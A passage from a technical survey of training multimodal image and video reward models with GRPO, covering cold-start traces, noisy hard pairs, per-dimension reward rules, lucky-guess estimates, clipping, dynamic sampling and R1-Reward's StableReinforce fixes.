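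For a cold start of this size, the conclusion seems right, and it is useful because it lets developers avoid a proprietary teacher. Both replacements are about as large as the 7B model they were teaching. But all three teachers had to match the same human labels before a trace was accepted, and there were only 1,200 traces. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with 200,000 traces, as in *R1-Reward*, where the student has far more of the teacher's reasoning to learn from. It also compares only accuracy. Two equally accurate models could still weigh realism and composition differently, for example, and that difference would carry over to a generator trained on their judgments.

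Wang and colleagues, who developed UnifiedReward-Think, place more importance on the teacher's role. They cite earlier work which found that reinforcement learning amplifies abilities a model already has but can't fundamentally extend them, and they suggest collecting more high-quality traces. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, with a cold start of about 48,000 image generation and editing cases. A teacher model proposes what to check in each case and then scores the image, while human experts review the proposed checks and calibrate the scores. Reinforcement learning then uses only about 4,000 pairs. Because the teacher and the experts supply judgment as well as format, changing the teacher would probably matter more than it did in VR-Thinker.

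A stronger teacher may not produce the most useful traces, because its wording can be very different from the student's. *Reason in the Words You Speak* (2026) tested a related setup for video questions, replacing one of the six responses sampled for each question with a teacher's trace. Inserting the trace unaltered hindered learning, so the paper proposes paraphrasing it in the student's style. Rejection sampling avoids the problem because the student generates every trace itself.

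### Hard pairs and wrong labels

UnifiedReward-Think and R1-Reward both reserve reinforcement learning for difficult pairs. UnifiedReward-Think keeps the pairs that the model being trained got wrong, while R1-Reward keeps those on which GPT-4o needed at least two attempts or failed all three. R1-Reward ran GPT-4o at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, so repeated attempts should be nearly identical. The paper's hard set is therefore nearly the same as the set of pairs on which GPT-4o disagreed with the label.

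A model can disagree with a label because either the model or the label is wrong, so selecting pairs by disagreement collects both kinds of error. If 100 of 1,000 pairs are mislabelled, a model that recognises the truly preferred output 80% of the time will disagree with the label on 180 of the 900 correctly labelled pairs and 80 of the 100 mislabelled ones. These 260 pairs form the hard set, and 31% of their labels are wrong, compared with 10% in the full data. If the model is right 90% of the time, half of the labels in the hard set are wrong. The pairs that go to rejection sampling have a lower share of wrong labels than the full data, with only 20 wrong out of 740 when the model is right 80% of the time.

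This arithmetic treats the model's errors and the annotators' errors as unrelated, but both should be more common on close pairs. Accounting for this changes the result only a little. If half of the pairs are close, with 18% wrong labels and 35% model errors, and the other half are clear, with 2% and 5%, the hard set still has 29% wrong labels.

Wrong labels do more damage on clear pairs than on close ones. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, distinguishes an annotator who is unreliable only on close comparisons from one who flips labels at random, including on easy comparisons. A wrong label on a close pair teaches the model little that is false, because the outputs are about equally good. On a clear pair, the label can reward a mistake. If seven of eight responses correctly prefer image A, but the eighth misreads the picture and prefers B, a flipped label gives the seven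 1 point each for their format and the eighth 2 points, because it also matches the label. The eighth response's reward is then 2.6 standard deviations above the group's mean, so GRPO strongly reinforces the one trace with a false observation.

Experiments on other tasks give some idea of how much wrong labels harm training. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with varying shares of wrong reference answers. Accuracy fell steadily as the share rose, with a measurable loss at 20–30%, and the paper found no safe level of noise. Wrong labels might do more harm in preference pairs. A wrong reference answer to a mathematics problem often matches none of the model's responses and so teaches nothing, but when there are only two options, a wrong label always rewards the wrong verdict.

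*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) is more reassuring. It trained a text reward model with half of its labels replaced at random, and the model still scored 0.757 on RewardBench, compared with 0.532 when all the labels were random. However, some random labels are correct by chance, and the noise was spread evenly, so correct labels remained in the majority for every kind of pair. Selecting examples by disagreement removes that protection. *CleanRM* (2026) argues theoretically that when an example's label is very likely to be wrong, the wrong label dominates the update and the reward model memorises it. *R1-Reward* makes five passes over its hard pairs, which gives it more opportunity to memorise wrong labels.

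It is uncertain how many labels are wrong in practice. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) ran an automatic error detector over several text preference datasets and found suspect labels in all of them, regardless of who annotated them, though such a detector can mistake an unusual preference for an error. For images and video, none of these papers directly measures how noisy hard pairs affect GRPO. UnifiedReward-Think and *R1-Reward* both improved when trained on their hard pairs, so the noise didn't prevent improvement, but neither compares hard pairs with a random sample of the same size. Wang and colleagues describe the pairs left for GRPO as "more challenging or ambiguous", and a single label is least trustworthy when the pair is ambiguous.

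Two later projects, *Reflect to Inform* (2026), on multimodal reasoning, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), on content moderation, sample several responses per example and discard examples the model always gets right or can't solve. The same rule would catch many flipped labels. If a pair is mislabelled and the model picks the truly better image 95% of the time, requiring at least two of eight responses to match the label would remove the pair 94% of the time. This requirement would also remove correctly labelled pairs that the model consistently gets wrong, which may be the most useful for training. A developer could send the discarded pairs back to annotators, who would check a short list instead of the whole dataset.

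The rule doesn't filter out close pairs. If a model is split evenly on a pair, that pair will nearly always pass, whatever its label. Bai and colleagues instead define difficulty by the gap between their cold-started model's scores for the two outputs, and sample from easy, medium and hard pairs. This at least limits the share of close pairs. They don't report how the mixture compares with hard pairs alone.

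### Starting with little or no multimodal reasoning

Teaching the reasoning format may not require teacher traces for images or video. *FLEX-Judge* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 1,000 traces that compare or score pieces of text, with no images and no reinforcement learning. The traces came from JudgeLRM, the text judge described earlier. Ko and colleagues kept traces whose ratings matched GPT-4o's and favoured long ones, assuming that long reasoning indicates a difficult example. Accuracy on VLRewardBench rose from 36.3% to 48.6%. On GenAI-Bench, with ties included, it rose from 31.9% to 43.3% for generated images and from 37.6% to 44.8% for videos.

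So learning to compare before deciding carries over from text to images. But the results are well below those of UnifiedReward, which scored 54.8% and 60.7% without reasoning on the same two parts of GenAI-Bench with ties included, though the two teams may have scored ties differently. Adding more text traces made the model better at judging text but worse at judging images, which Ko and colleagues attribute to forgetting. They also tried 1,000 traces about images and got a worse model, which scored 43.8% on VLRewardBench. They conclude that the quality of the traces matters more than whether they involve images, but the image traces differed in both respects, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Text traces look most useful as a cold start that takes few resources before GRPO on labelled images, a combination they didn't test.

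Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, skipped the cold start. They had about 40,000 pairs of answers to questions about images, each with a GPT-written rationale, and discarded the rationales so that the model wouldn't just copy GPT's criteria. They then ran GRPO directly on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a prompt that asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 50.7% to 61.5% on VLRewardBench and from 71.8% to 74.7% on the benchmark from MM-RLHF. Some of the preference labels came from GPT, so the training still relied partly on GPT's judgments.

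This conflicts with the weak results of direct reinforcement learning in *R1-Reward*, which started from the same model. However, Zhang and colleagues publish no figures for that attempt, and their original algorithm also collapsed in other tests, so the missing cold start may not have been the main problem. Their final model scores 71.9% on VLRewardBench, compared with 61.5% for LLaVA-Critic-R1, but they used five times as many pairs and a different algorithm and reward. Even the untrained Qwen model scores 50.7% in one of these papers and 36.3% in another, so differences between papers on this benchmark are hard to interpret.

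With the reasoning prompt, the untrained model scored 52.1% on VLRewardBench, slightly better than without it, so it must already have been producing verdicts that a program could read. This may be why direct GRPO was possible. For a format that consists of a trace and a verdict, a developer can sample a few hundred responses and count how many are well formed before collecting any teacher traces. If most are, GRPO has usable responses to learn from at the start. Tool calls or a verdict on four dimensions will more often need the cold start.

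## Writing the reward rules

Once a model can write readable verdicts, what it learns from GRPO depends on which responses earn more than the others in their group. The simplest rule in common use is the one Wang and colleagues chose for UnifiedReward-Think:

r = r_format + r_accuracy

The format term is 1 if the response contains both a tagged block of reasoning and a tagged answer, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy term is 1 if the text in the answer block exactly matches the correct answer, such as "Image 1 is better", and 0 otherwise. The answer "The first image is better" therefore scores 0 for accuracy, although it makes the same judgment. This strictness should do little harm after a cold start, because by then the model has learned the standard wording.

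Suppose five of eight responses are right and get a reward of 2, two are wrong and get 1, and one has no readable verdict and gets 0. The group's mean reward is 1.5. The right responses get an advantage of +0.7, the wrong ones −0.7 and the unreadable one −2.1. With the accuracy reward alone, the wrong and unreadable responses would all get −1.3. So the format reward makes GRPO discourage the unreadable response more strongly than the wrong ones. Once every response is well formed, the format reward raises each response's reward and the mean by 1, so it no longer affects the advantages.

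The format reward can also reinforce mistakes. If seven responses are well formed but don't match the label, and the eighth is unreadable, the first seven score above the group's mean and get an advantage of +0.4 each. GRPO then makes them slightly more likely.

Some projects don't use a format reward. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) trains VideoGRM, a model that compares answers to questions about videos, with a reward of 1 for choosing the right answer and 0 for anything else. *VA-Judger* doesn't use a format reward either, and its finished model gave a readable verdict on all 1,150 test pairs. But the model had already gone through two supervised stages in the same format, so this result is weak evidence of what would happen if GRPO started without those stages.

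### A reward for each dimension

A rule that checks only the verdict pays for a false claim about motion whenever the verdict is right. Wang and colleagues, in VR-Thinker, therefore divide the accuracy reward between the overall judgment and the dimensions:

r_accuracy = α × (1 if the overall judgment is right, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (number of dimensions judged correctly ÷ d)

Here d is the number of dimensions, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the overall judgment. With three dimensions and α = 0.5, the overall judgment is worth 0.5 and each dimension about 0.17.

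For the frisbee videos, the labels were video 1 for text alignment, a tie for visual quality, video 2 for motion and video 1 overall. Five possible responses would earn the following accuracy rewards:

| Response | α = 1 (overall only) | α = 0.5 | α = 0 (dimensions only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four judgments right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Motion wrongly given to video 1, the rest right | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
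| Video 1 on all four | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| All dimensions right, but video 2 overall | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Video 2 on all four | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

At α = 0.5, a model gets a higher reward for naming video 1 four times than for judging every dimension correctly but weighing the dimensions differently from the annotator. This shortcut still earns a reasonably high reward, though less than under a verdict-only rule.

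The earlier group of eight responses about the dog shows roughly how much the change helps. Three responses chose video 1 and wrongly preferred its motion, two chose video 1 and judged the motion correctly, and three judged the motion correctly but chose video 2. Assume that all eight were right about text alignment and visual quality. With α = 1, the three responses with the false claim each have an advantage of +0.77. With α = 0.5, this falls to +0.41, while the advantage of the two fully correct responses rises to +1.22. GRPO still reinforces the false claim, but less strongly. In this group, α would have to be below about 0.36 for the update to discourage it. The threshold depends on the mix of responses, but weighting the verdict and the dimensions equally doesn't guarantee that GRPO corrects a false statement about one dimension.

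Wang and colleagues compared training on the overall judgment only, on the dimensions only, and on the even mix. The even mix did best, and a search over values of α also led them to 0.5. They measured only the accuracy of the overall judgment, so it isn't surprising that the model trained only on the dimensions did worse. The more informative result is that adding a reward for the dimensions made the overall judgment more accurate.

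Their explanation is that dimension rewards make lucky guesses rarer. These rewards could instead help by giving GRPO more to learn from. When all eight responses choose the right video, a verdict-only rule gives them identical rewards, whereas the mixed rule gives higher rewards to those that also judged motion correctly. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. It also depends on overall labels for the VideoGen-Reward pairs, which make up most of the training data, and the origin of those labels is unexplained.

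### Estimating lucky guesses

The argument about luck comes with a short derivation. Let N be the number of possible answers and p the share of responses that are right. Wang and colleagues suppose that a share q of the responses find the evidence that settles the question and so answer correctly. The remaining 1 − q pick one of the N answers at random, and one in N of those guesses is right:

p = q + (1 − q)/N

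The lucky responses are the last term, (1 − q)/N. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives 1 − p = (1 − q)(N − 1)/N, and dividing this by N − 1 gives the lucky share in terms of the accuracy that a developer can observe:

lucky share = (1 − q)/N = (1 − p)/(N − 1)

With ties allowed, N is 3 for one judgment and 81 for VR-Thinker's four. Wang and colleagues work out both cases at p = 0.7, and the formula extends easily to a question without ties:

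| Question | N | Lucky responses, as a share of all responses | Lucky responses, as a share of right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment, no ties | 2 | 30% | 43% |
| One judgment, ties allowed | 3 | 15% | 21% |
| Three dimensions and overall, ties allowed | 81 | 0.375% | 0.5% |

Splitting a pair into single-dimension examples makes the question clearer but, by this estimate, easier to guess. Dropping ties as a possible answer doubles the estimated share of lucky responses, which is another reason to keep them. With ties, a split example is no easier to guess than the ordinary question of which video is better overall, which also has three possible answers.

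### How far the estimate holds

Wang and colleagues don't measure how many responses are lucky. The checks in this part are also based on reasoning from the formula, with assumed figures where noted.

The table uses 70% accuracy in every row. But if four independent judgments are each right 70% of the time, as in the earlier filtering example, all four are right in only 24% of responses. The formula then gives a lucky share of 0.95%, which is about 4% of the fully right responses. That 4% is about seven times the share in the table, but still far below the 21% for a single judgment. Real judgments are correlated, so the accuracy on all four would probably be between 24% and 70%.

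A more serious problem is that models don't guess at random among 81 answers. A model that hasn't found the evidence may have a vague preference for one video and give it every dimension. To allow for such habits, let g be the chance that a guess is right, however the model makes it. The formula becomes:

lucky share = g(1 − p)/(1 − g)

Setting g = 1/N gives the original estimate. Suppose instead that annotators prefer the same video on all four questions for 30% of pairs. A model that picks a video at random and gives it as the answer to all four questions will be fully right on 15% of pairs, compared with 1.2% if it guessed each answer independently. If 40% of its responses are fully right, about 11% of all responses are right by luck, compared with 0.75% under the original formula, which removes most of the supposed advantage over a single judgment.

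How much reward this habit earns depends on how often the dimensions favour different videos. In *McSc*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a strong negative correlation between the amount of motion in a video and its visual quality. If human labels showed the same pattern, naming the same video on every dimension would often fail. But their analysis uses scores from their own reward model, and amount of motion isn't the same as the motion quality that VideoGen-Reward's annotators judged, which also covers steadiness and realism. In the frisbee pair, the dimensions favour different videos, so naming one video four times can never earn full reward. This is a further reason to include plenty of pairs like it in joint training.

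Guessing habits affect single-dimension questions too. If 59% of the motion labels are ties, as in VideoGen-RewardBench, a model that answers "tie" whenever it lacks evidence guesses correctly 59% of the time (g = 0.59). At 70% accuracy, 43% of its responses are then correct by luck. Balancing the three answers equally brings this back to 15%, so the estimate for a split dataset assumes that the developer has balanced it.

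A preference for the first or second position can be strong, but it is less of a problem here. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* reports a position-bias score between 31 and 43 for R1-Reward, depending on the setting, and 0 for Skywork-VL-Reward, which scores each answer separately. But if the training data shows every pair in both orders, a model that falls back on "video 1" is right no more often than one that guesses at random. GRPO may even correct this habit more easily than random guessing. Suppose that in a group of eight responses, five find the evidence and three always guess "video 1". When video 1 is the right answer, all eight are right and the model learns nothing. When video 2 is right, the three guesses fall below the mean reward and become less likely. If the three guessed at random instead, some would be right when others were wrong, and GRPO would reinforce the right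 ones.

The estimate differs from the actual reward mainly because it ignores partial credit. The 0.375% counts only responses that guess all four judgments correctly, but VR-Thinker also rewards responses that guess some of them. A model that guesses every judgment at random would earn an average accuracy reward of 1/3 for any α, the same as it would earn on one question with three possible answers. With α = 0.5, about 36% of its responses would earn at least half of the accuracy reward. The estimate fits VR-Thinker's rejection sampling better than its GRPO stage, because rejection sampling keeps only responses with every judgment right.

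Whether partial credit does harm depends on the other responses in the group. If four of the eight responses are fully right and the others are random guesses, the mean reward is about 0.67, and a guess that earns 0.5 becomes less likely. If all eight are guesses, the mean is about 0.33, and GRPO reinforces the same guess. Partly lucky responses therefore do the most harm on pairs the model can hardly judge, and selecting only hard pairs for GRPO produces more groups made up mostly of guesses.

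A developer could remove partial credit by rewarding a response only when all four judgments are right. If 24% of responses met that standard, 11% of groups of eight would contain none that did, and the share would be larger on harder pairs. The model would learn nothing about accuracy from those groups, so this protection against lucky guesses would waste a lot of training data.

Lucky guesses also harm training less than one might expect from the percentages. Over many balanced examples, a response based on evidence earns the full accuracy reward, while a random guess averages 1/3, or 1/2 without ties. GRPO therefore still favours looking for evidence, though it learns more slowly. A shortcut that matches the labels better than chance, such as judging motion by overall preference, causes more persistent errors. The number of possible answers is a poor guide to that risk, so it seems a weak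 reason to prefer joint examples to separate ones.

### Combining single-dimension and joint rewards

*McSc* uses both formats in turn. In the first stage of training, Yang and colleagues split human annotations into questions that each cover one dimension, and train with GRPO. Each response can earn one point for format, one for matching the dimension's label and one if the model itself judges that the reasoning supports the answer. In the next stage, the model compares two videos on every dimension and then gives an overall preference. The reward in this stage has one point each for the overall structure, the format of the dimension sections (averaged over the dimensions) and the final preference.

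This later reward doesn't check whether the dimension judgments are right. Once the model has learned the format, only the final preference makes one response's reward differ from another's. For the frisbee videos, a response with the false claim about motion would earn as much as a fully correct one. Yang and colleagues rely on the single-dimension stage to teach the model to judge motion correctly, and the later training could gradually undo some of that.

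Their experiments support using both stages. On GenAI-Bench videos, with ties excluded, the full model reached 82.7%, compared with 80.8% without the single-dimension stage and 79.2% without the joint stage. On MonetBench, another set of human preferences between videos, the corresponding figures were 81.5%, 79.5% and 78.1%. The single-dimension stage therefore added about two points, but this gain includes the effect of the self-assessment reward and possibly of longer training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the labels. They also didn't try adding the correctness of the dimensions to the joint reward, which would have required nothing extra for pairs that already have those labels.

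### Rewarding the reasons people gave

The reward in *VA-Judger* uses the dimensions that annotators marked as reasons for their choice. The model scores each clip from 1 to 10 on five dimensions, adds up the scores and names the better clip. Half of the reward depends on this final answer. The other half is the share of marked dimensions on which the model gave the annotators' preferred clip a strictly higher score.

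Suppose an annotator prefers a clip because it follows the prompt, marks only prompt alignment, and also thinks that the other clip looks better. Three responses give the preferred clip a higher score for prompt alignment:

- One gives the other clip the higher score for video quality and still chooses the preferred clip. It earns 1.
- Another gives the preferred clip the higher score on all five dimensions and chooses it. It also earns 1, despite being wrong about video quality.
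- The last gives the other clip such a high score for video quality that its total is higher, and chooses that clip. It earns 0.5.

The reward doesn't encourage the model to identify the conflict, and the easiest way to earn it in full is to score the preferred clip higher on every dimension. A model that guesses a winner and scores it higher on everything gets 1 when the guess is right and 0 when it is wrong, as it would under a verdict-only rule with two answers. The dimension reward does discourage responses that choose the right clip but score it lower on the dimension the annotator cited. *VA-Judger* gives this kind of mismatch as its reason for adding the reward.

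The total is also a plain sum, so the model can't give prompt alignment a larger weight than video quality. To match the annotator's choice, it has to exaggerate the difference in prompt alignment or understate the difference in video quality. This matters to a developer who wants to use the five scores separately when training a generator, because the scores may reflect these adjustments as well as what the model saw in the videos.

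The finished *VA-Judger* model agreed with human choices on 68.4% of the benchmark, compared with 57.8% for the untuned Qwen3-Omni using written reasoning. On pairs from video generators that VA-Judger hadn't seen in training, the two models scored 63.4% and 55.0%. These gains come from two supervised stages and GRPO together, so they don't show how much the dimension reward contributed, or whether GRPO would have done as well by rewarding only the final answer.

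### Rewarding the size of a difference

A matching rule treats a narrow win and a clear win alike. For *RewardVerse*, which asks about one dimension at a time and scores each video from 1 to 5, Tang and colleagues replaced the match with a graded reward:

r_preference = σ(score of the preferred video − score of the other)

Here σ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability in the Bradley-Terry formula. A gap of 0.2 gives a reward of 0.55 and a gap of 1.5 gives 0.82, although both responses rank the videos correctly. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 1 in the wrong direction gives 0.27.

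The graded reward always favours a larger gap, even when people saw only a slight difference. Tang and colleagues therefore add a separate training loss, equal to the absolute difference between the predicted gap and the gap in human scores, divided by 4. If the human gap is 0.5, the response with a gap of 1.5 has a loss of 0.25 and the one with a gap of 0.2 has a loss of 0.075. This loss discourages exaggerated gaps, but it requires human scores for both videos, whereas a matching rule needs only a preference label.

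Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, compare the size and direction of differences on several dimensions at once, for generated and edited images. Each training pair comes with a rubric that lists dimensions and weights adding up to 1, and with reference scores from 0 to 4 for both images. For each dimension, the program subtracts image B's score from image A's in the response and in the reference, then calculates:

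b = 1 − |response's gap − reference gap| / 8

The rule multiplies b by 1 if both gaps favour the same image or both are ties, by 0.6 if only one is a tie, and by 0.1 if they favour opposite images. The reward is the weighted sum of these products over the dimensions. If the reference gap is one point, a tie earns 0.525 before weighting, a one-point gap in the right direction earns 1, and one in the wrong direction earns 0.075. A model that is more than about 49% sure of the direction therefore earns more on average by picking an image than by calling a tie, so partial credit for ties shouldn't on its own lead it to call everything a tie.

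An example from Kan and colleagues has the prompt "writer creates stories, Overhead shot". Image B is better overall because of its camera angle, but image A shows the theme better. In the table, response 1 is theirs and response 2 is a hypothetical addition. Each pair of numbers gives the scores for A and B:

| Dimension | Weight | Reference | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera perspective | 0.40 | 1, 4 | 0, 4 | 3, 4 |
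| Depiction of the theme | 0.30 | 4, 2 | 2, 3 | 4, 0 |
| Structural integrity | 0.30 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Weighted total | | 1.6, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.1 | 2.7, 2.2 |
| Preferred image | | B | B | A |
| Reward | | | 0.631 | 0.825 |

Response 1 chooses the right image but reverses the judgment on the theme, so it loses almost all of the reward for that dimension. A verdict-only rule would have given it the full reward. So this reward, unlike *VA-Judger*'s, encourages the model to record conflicts between dimensions.

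Response 2 gets the direction right on every dimension but misjudges the sizes of the gaps, so its total favours the wrong image. It still earns more than response 1 because the formula has no term for the final preference. If half of the reward depended on the final preference and half on the dimensions, response 1 would earn 0.82 and response 2 would earn 0.41.

The reference scores also need more caution than human labels for each dimension would. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the rubrics and scores after seeing which image people preferred, so people may never have judged that image A showed the theme better. When Kan and colleagues had three models write rubrics for the same pairs and labels, the average overlap between the rubrics' dimensions was only 0.53. Using a different teacher model would therefore have changed which judgments were rewarded for many of the images.

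GRPO with this reward improved on supervised fine-tuning in all 12 comparisons, across two model sizes and six benchmarks, but only by 0.2 to 2.2 points. The paper doesn't compare it with GRPO that rewards only the final preference. A related experiment with supervised fine-tuning suggests that feedback on dimensions is useful. Models trained on complete rubrics and scores beat models trained only on preference labels in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 1.2 to 5.1 points. But training on the rubrics also transferred Gemini's knowledge about the images, which may explain part of the advantage.

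## Running the GRPO update and keeping it stable

The reward rules give each response one number, and GRPO uses those numbers to update the model's weights. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a variant of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method. PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward of several responses to the same input, which saves the memory and computation the second model would need.

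### One update, step by step

For each training example, a round of GRPO has six steps:

1. A frozen copy of the current model, π_old, writes G responses, o₁ to o_G.
2. A program applies the reward rules and returns the rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the same advantage.
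4. For each token, the program divides the probability under the model in training, π_θ, by the probability under π_old. This ratio, ρᵢₜ, is 1 if nothing has changed and 1.3 if the token has become 30% more likely.
5. The program limits (clips) the ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, multiplies both the clipped and the unclipped ratio by the advantage, and keeps the smaller product.
6. It subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, π_ref, usually the model as it was when reinforcement learning began.

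The optimiser then adjusts the weights to increase the average over all tokens and responses:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ] − βDᵢₜ }

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty D is x − log x − 1, where x is the token's probability under π_ref divided by its probability under π_θ. D is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

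Suppose eight responses about a pair are all well formed and six match the label. With one point for format and one for accuracy, the six score 2 and the other two score 1. The mean is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right response has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The advantages sum to zero, so the two wrong responses together have as much weight as the six right ones.

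Any false remark in a response that reaches the right answer also gets an advantage of +0.58. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same uniform advantage in text reward models.

### What the clip and the penalty do

At the first update after sampling, π_θ and π_old are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* makes only one update per round of sampling, so its clip never has an effect. For VR-Thinker, Wang and colleagues refresh π_old only every four batches, so the ratios can move away from 1 in between.

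With the common setting ε = 0.2, the clip would affect tokens from the group of eight as follows:

| Response | Ratio of one token | Unclipped product | Clipped product | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.3 | 0.75 | 0.69 | No further increase |
| Right | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.46 | Still becomes more likely |
| Wrong | 0.7 | −1.21 | −1.39 | No further decrease |
| Wrong | 1.3 | −2.25 | −2.08 | Still becomes less likely |

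GRPO keeps the smaller product. When that is the clipped one, small changes in the token's probability don't affect it, so the reward contributes no gradient for that token. Clipping therefore stops the reward from moving a token's probability further once it has gone far enough in the intended direction, but still lets the reward correct a probability that has moved the wrong way.

The VR-Thinker and UnifiedReward-Think papers print a different formula. UnifiedReward-Think takes the smaller of the two ratios first and then multiplies it by the advantage. This gives the same result for right responses but reverses the protection for wrong ones. It would keep lowering a token's probability without limit, and would stop correcting a token whose probability had risen by more than 20%. This is probably a notation error, because VR-Thinker's training code is adapted from OpenRLHF, an established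 library, but anyone implementing GRPO from these papers should use the formula from *DeepSeekMath*.

The clip also restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. *DAPO* (2025), which adapts GRPO for long mathematical reasoning, raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. This improved its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 36 to 38. The higher limit might also help a reward model when it rarely mentions the detail that decides a pair, such as a bent wheel.

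The drift penalty is small for ordinary changes. If a token's probability rises from 0.5 under the reference model to 0.6, D is 0.016, and with β = 0.04 the penalty is 0.0006. If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the penalty is 0.27, which is large enough to matter next to an advantage of 0.58. The penalty therefore mainly keeps the model from abandoning wording that the reference model often used. *DAPO* removes it, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. That argument is weaker for a reward model that has already learned its format in a cold start and should keep it.

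### Groups with identical rewards

When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the group uses as much computation as any other without its rewards changing the model. If all responses are well formed and each matches the label with probability p, the chance of such a group is:

p^n + (1 − p)^n

where n is the number of responses. For p = 0.7 and n = 8, this is 5.8%. VR-Thinker's appendix gives 16.7% for the same values, which is close to the correct result for p = 0.8. At p = 0.9 the chance is 43%, so the problem grows as the model improves.

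These groups can be more common than average accuracy suggests. If a model is right 95% of the time on half of the pairs and 45% on the other half, its average accuracy is 70%, but 34% of its groups of eight have identical rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculated the share for 215,608 mathematics problems, based on a language model's 64 attempts at each. It was 44% for groups of eight and 17% for groups of 64. About 11% of the problems had been solved either every time or never, and a larger group wouldn't help with those.

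Preference pairs should produce fewer groups that are entirely wrong, since a guess between two options is right half the time.

*DAPO* handles these groups with dynamic sampling. It draws more prompts than it needs, discards those whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. Without this step, a batch of 64 pairs with 43% identical groups would have only about 36 useful pairs, and the update would be noisier. Dynamic sampling raised *DAPO*'s AIME score from 42 to 50, the largest gain of any technique in its step-by-step comparison. But it was added last and might have helped less on its own. VR-Thinker also uses dynamic sampling, but Wang and colleagues don't test the model without it.

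This requires extra sampling (*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, 2025). At p = 0.7 a developer needs about 1.06 times as many groups to fill a batch, and at p = 0.9 about 1.8 times as many. A simulation by Bay and Yearick that began with the difficulty levels of the mathematics problems required 3.5 times as many.

*DAPO* argues that this needn't slow training, because the system already spends most of its time waiting for the longest responses, which in that work could run to 20,480 tokens. A video reward model writes much shorter traces, and each additional pair adds thousands of video tokens, so the slowdown is probably more noticeable.

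### Why graded rewards help

VR-Thinker splits the accuracy reward evenly between the overall judgment and the three dimensions, which makes groups with identical rewards rarer. If all four judgments are independent and each is right 90% of the time, all eight rewards are identical in 3.4% of groups, compared with 43% when only the overall judgment counts. If each is right 70% of the time, the share is about 0.01%, compared with 5.8%. In practice the judgments are correlated, so the improvement will be smaller.

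Joint examples have this advantage over single-dimension ones, which have only a right and a wrong answer and so keep the higher rate. A developer who combines dynamic sampling with graded rewards should therefore discard only groups whose rewards are all equal. Discarding every group with the same overall verdict would lose the information from the dimensions.

Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of graded rewards. If seven responses get everything right and the eighth misjudges only motion, the accuracy rewards are 1 and 0.83. The eighth response's advantage is −2.65, the same as if all four of its judgments had been wrong. The size of the gaps between rewards affects the update only when a group contains three or more reward levels.

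### Why R1-Reward changed its algorithm

Identical groups waste computation, but they don't usually make training fail. Zhang and colleagues had a more serious problem when they first trained R1-Reward with Reinforce++, which normalises over the whole batch instead of over the responses to one pair. The run collapsed around step 150, when the loss stopped being a valid number and the model wrote garbled text up to the length limit. They identified two causes and named their modified algorithm StableReinforce.

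One cause is the normalisation. Late in training, nearly every response in a batch may be right. With 255 rewards of 1 and one 0, the wrong response has an advantage of about −16, while each right one has only +0.06. The wrong response, which may just be mislabelled, then has as much weight as the other 255 combined. R1-Reward's rewards take a few more values than 0 and 1, partly because a second model checks whether the trace supports the verdict, but they can be just as lopsided.

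The other cause is the probability ratio. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a response has an advantage of −1 and the log-probability of one of its tokens rises from −10 to −0.1. The ratio and the token's loss are then both e^9.9, or about 19,930, whereas a typical loss is around 1. The ordinary clip doesn't limit this loss, because the token's probability has moved in the wrong direction and the algorithm is supposed to correct it.

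StableReinforce adds a safeguard for each cause:

- Before calculating the exponential, it limits the logarithm of the ratio so that the ratio stays between 0.001 and 1,000.
- It sets any advantage more than three standard deviations from the mean to zero.

The early clip prevents numerical overflow. In the published code it also removes the clipped token from the update, because a clipped value has no gradient. The clip catches only extreme cases, so another token in the same example, with a ratio of 134, keeps its full effect.

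Zhang and colleagues point out that large ratios become more likely when developers remove the drift penalty and make several updates from one set of responses. R1-Reward starts with a penalty coefficient of zero. A developer who keeps the penalty and samples new responses for every update should need the early clip much less often.

These are the VLRewardBench results, in per cent, with and without each safeguard:

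| Version | General questions | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | 59.9 | 72.3 | 60.0 | 64.8 |
| Reinforce++ | – | – | – | Collapsed |
| StableReinforce without the early clip | 62.1 | 77.4 | 61.2 | 67.4 |
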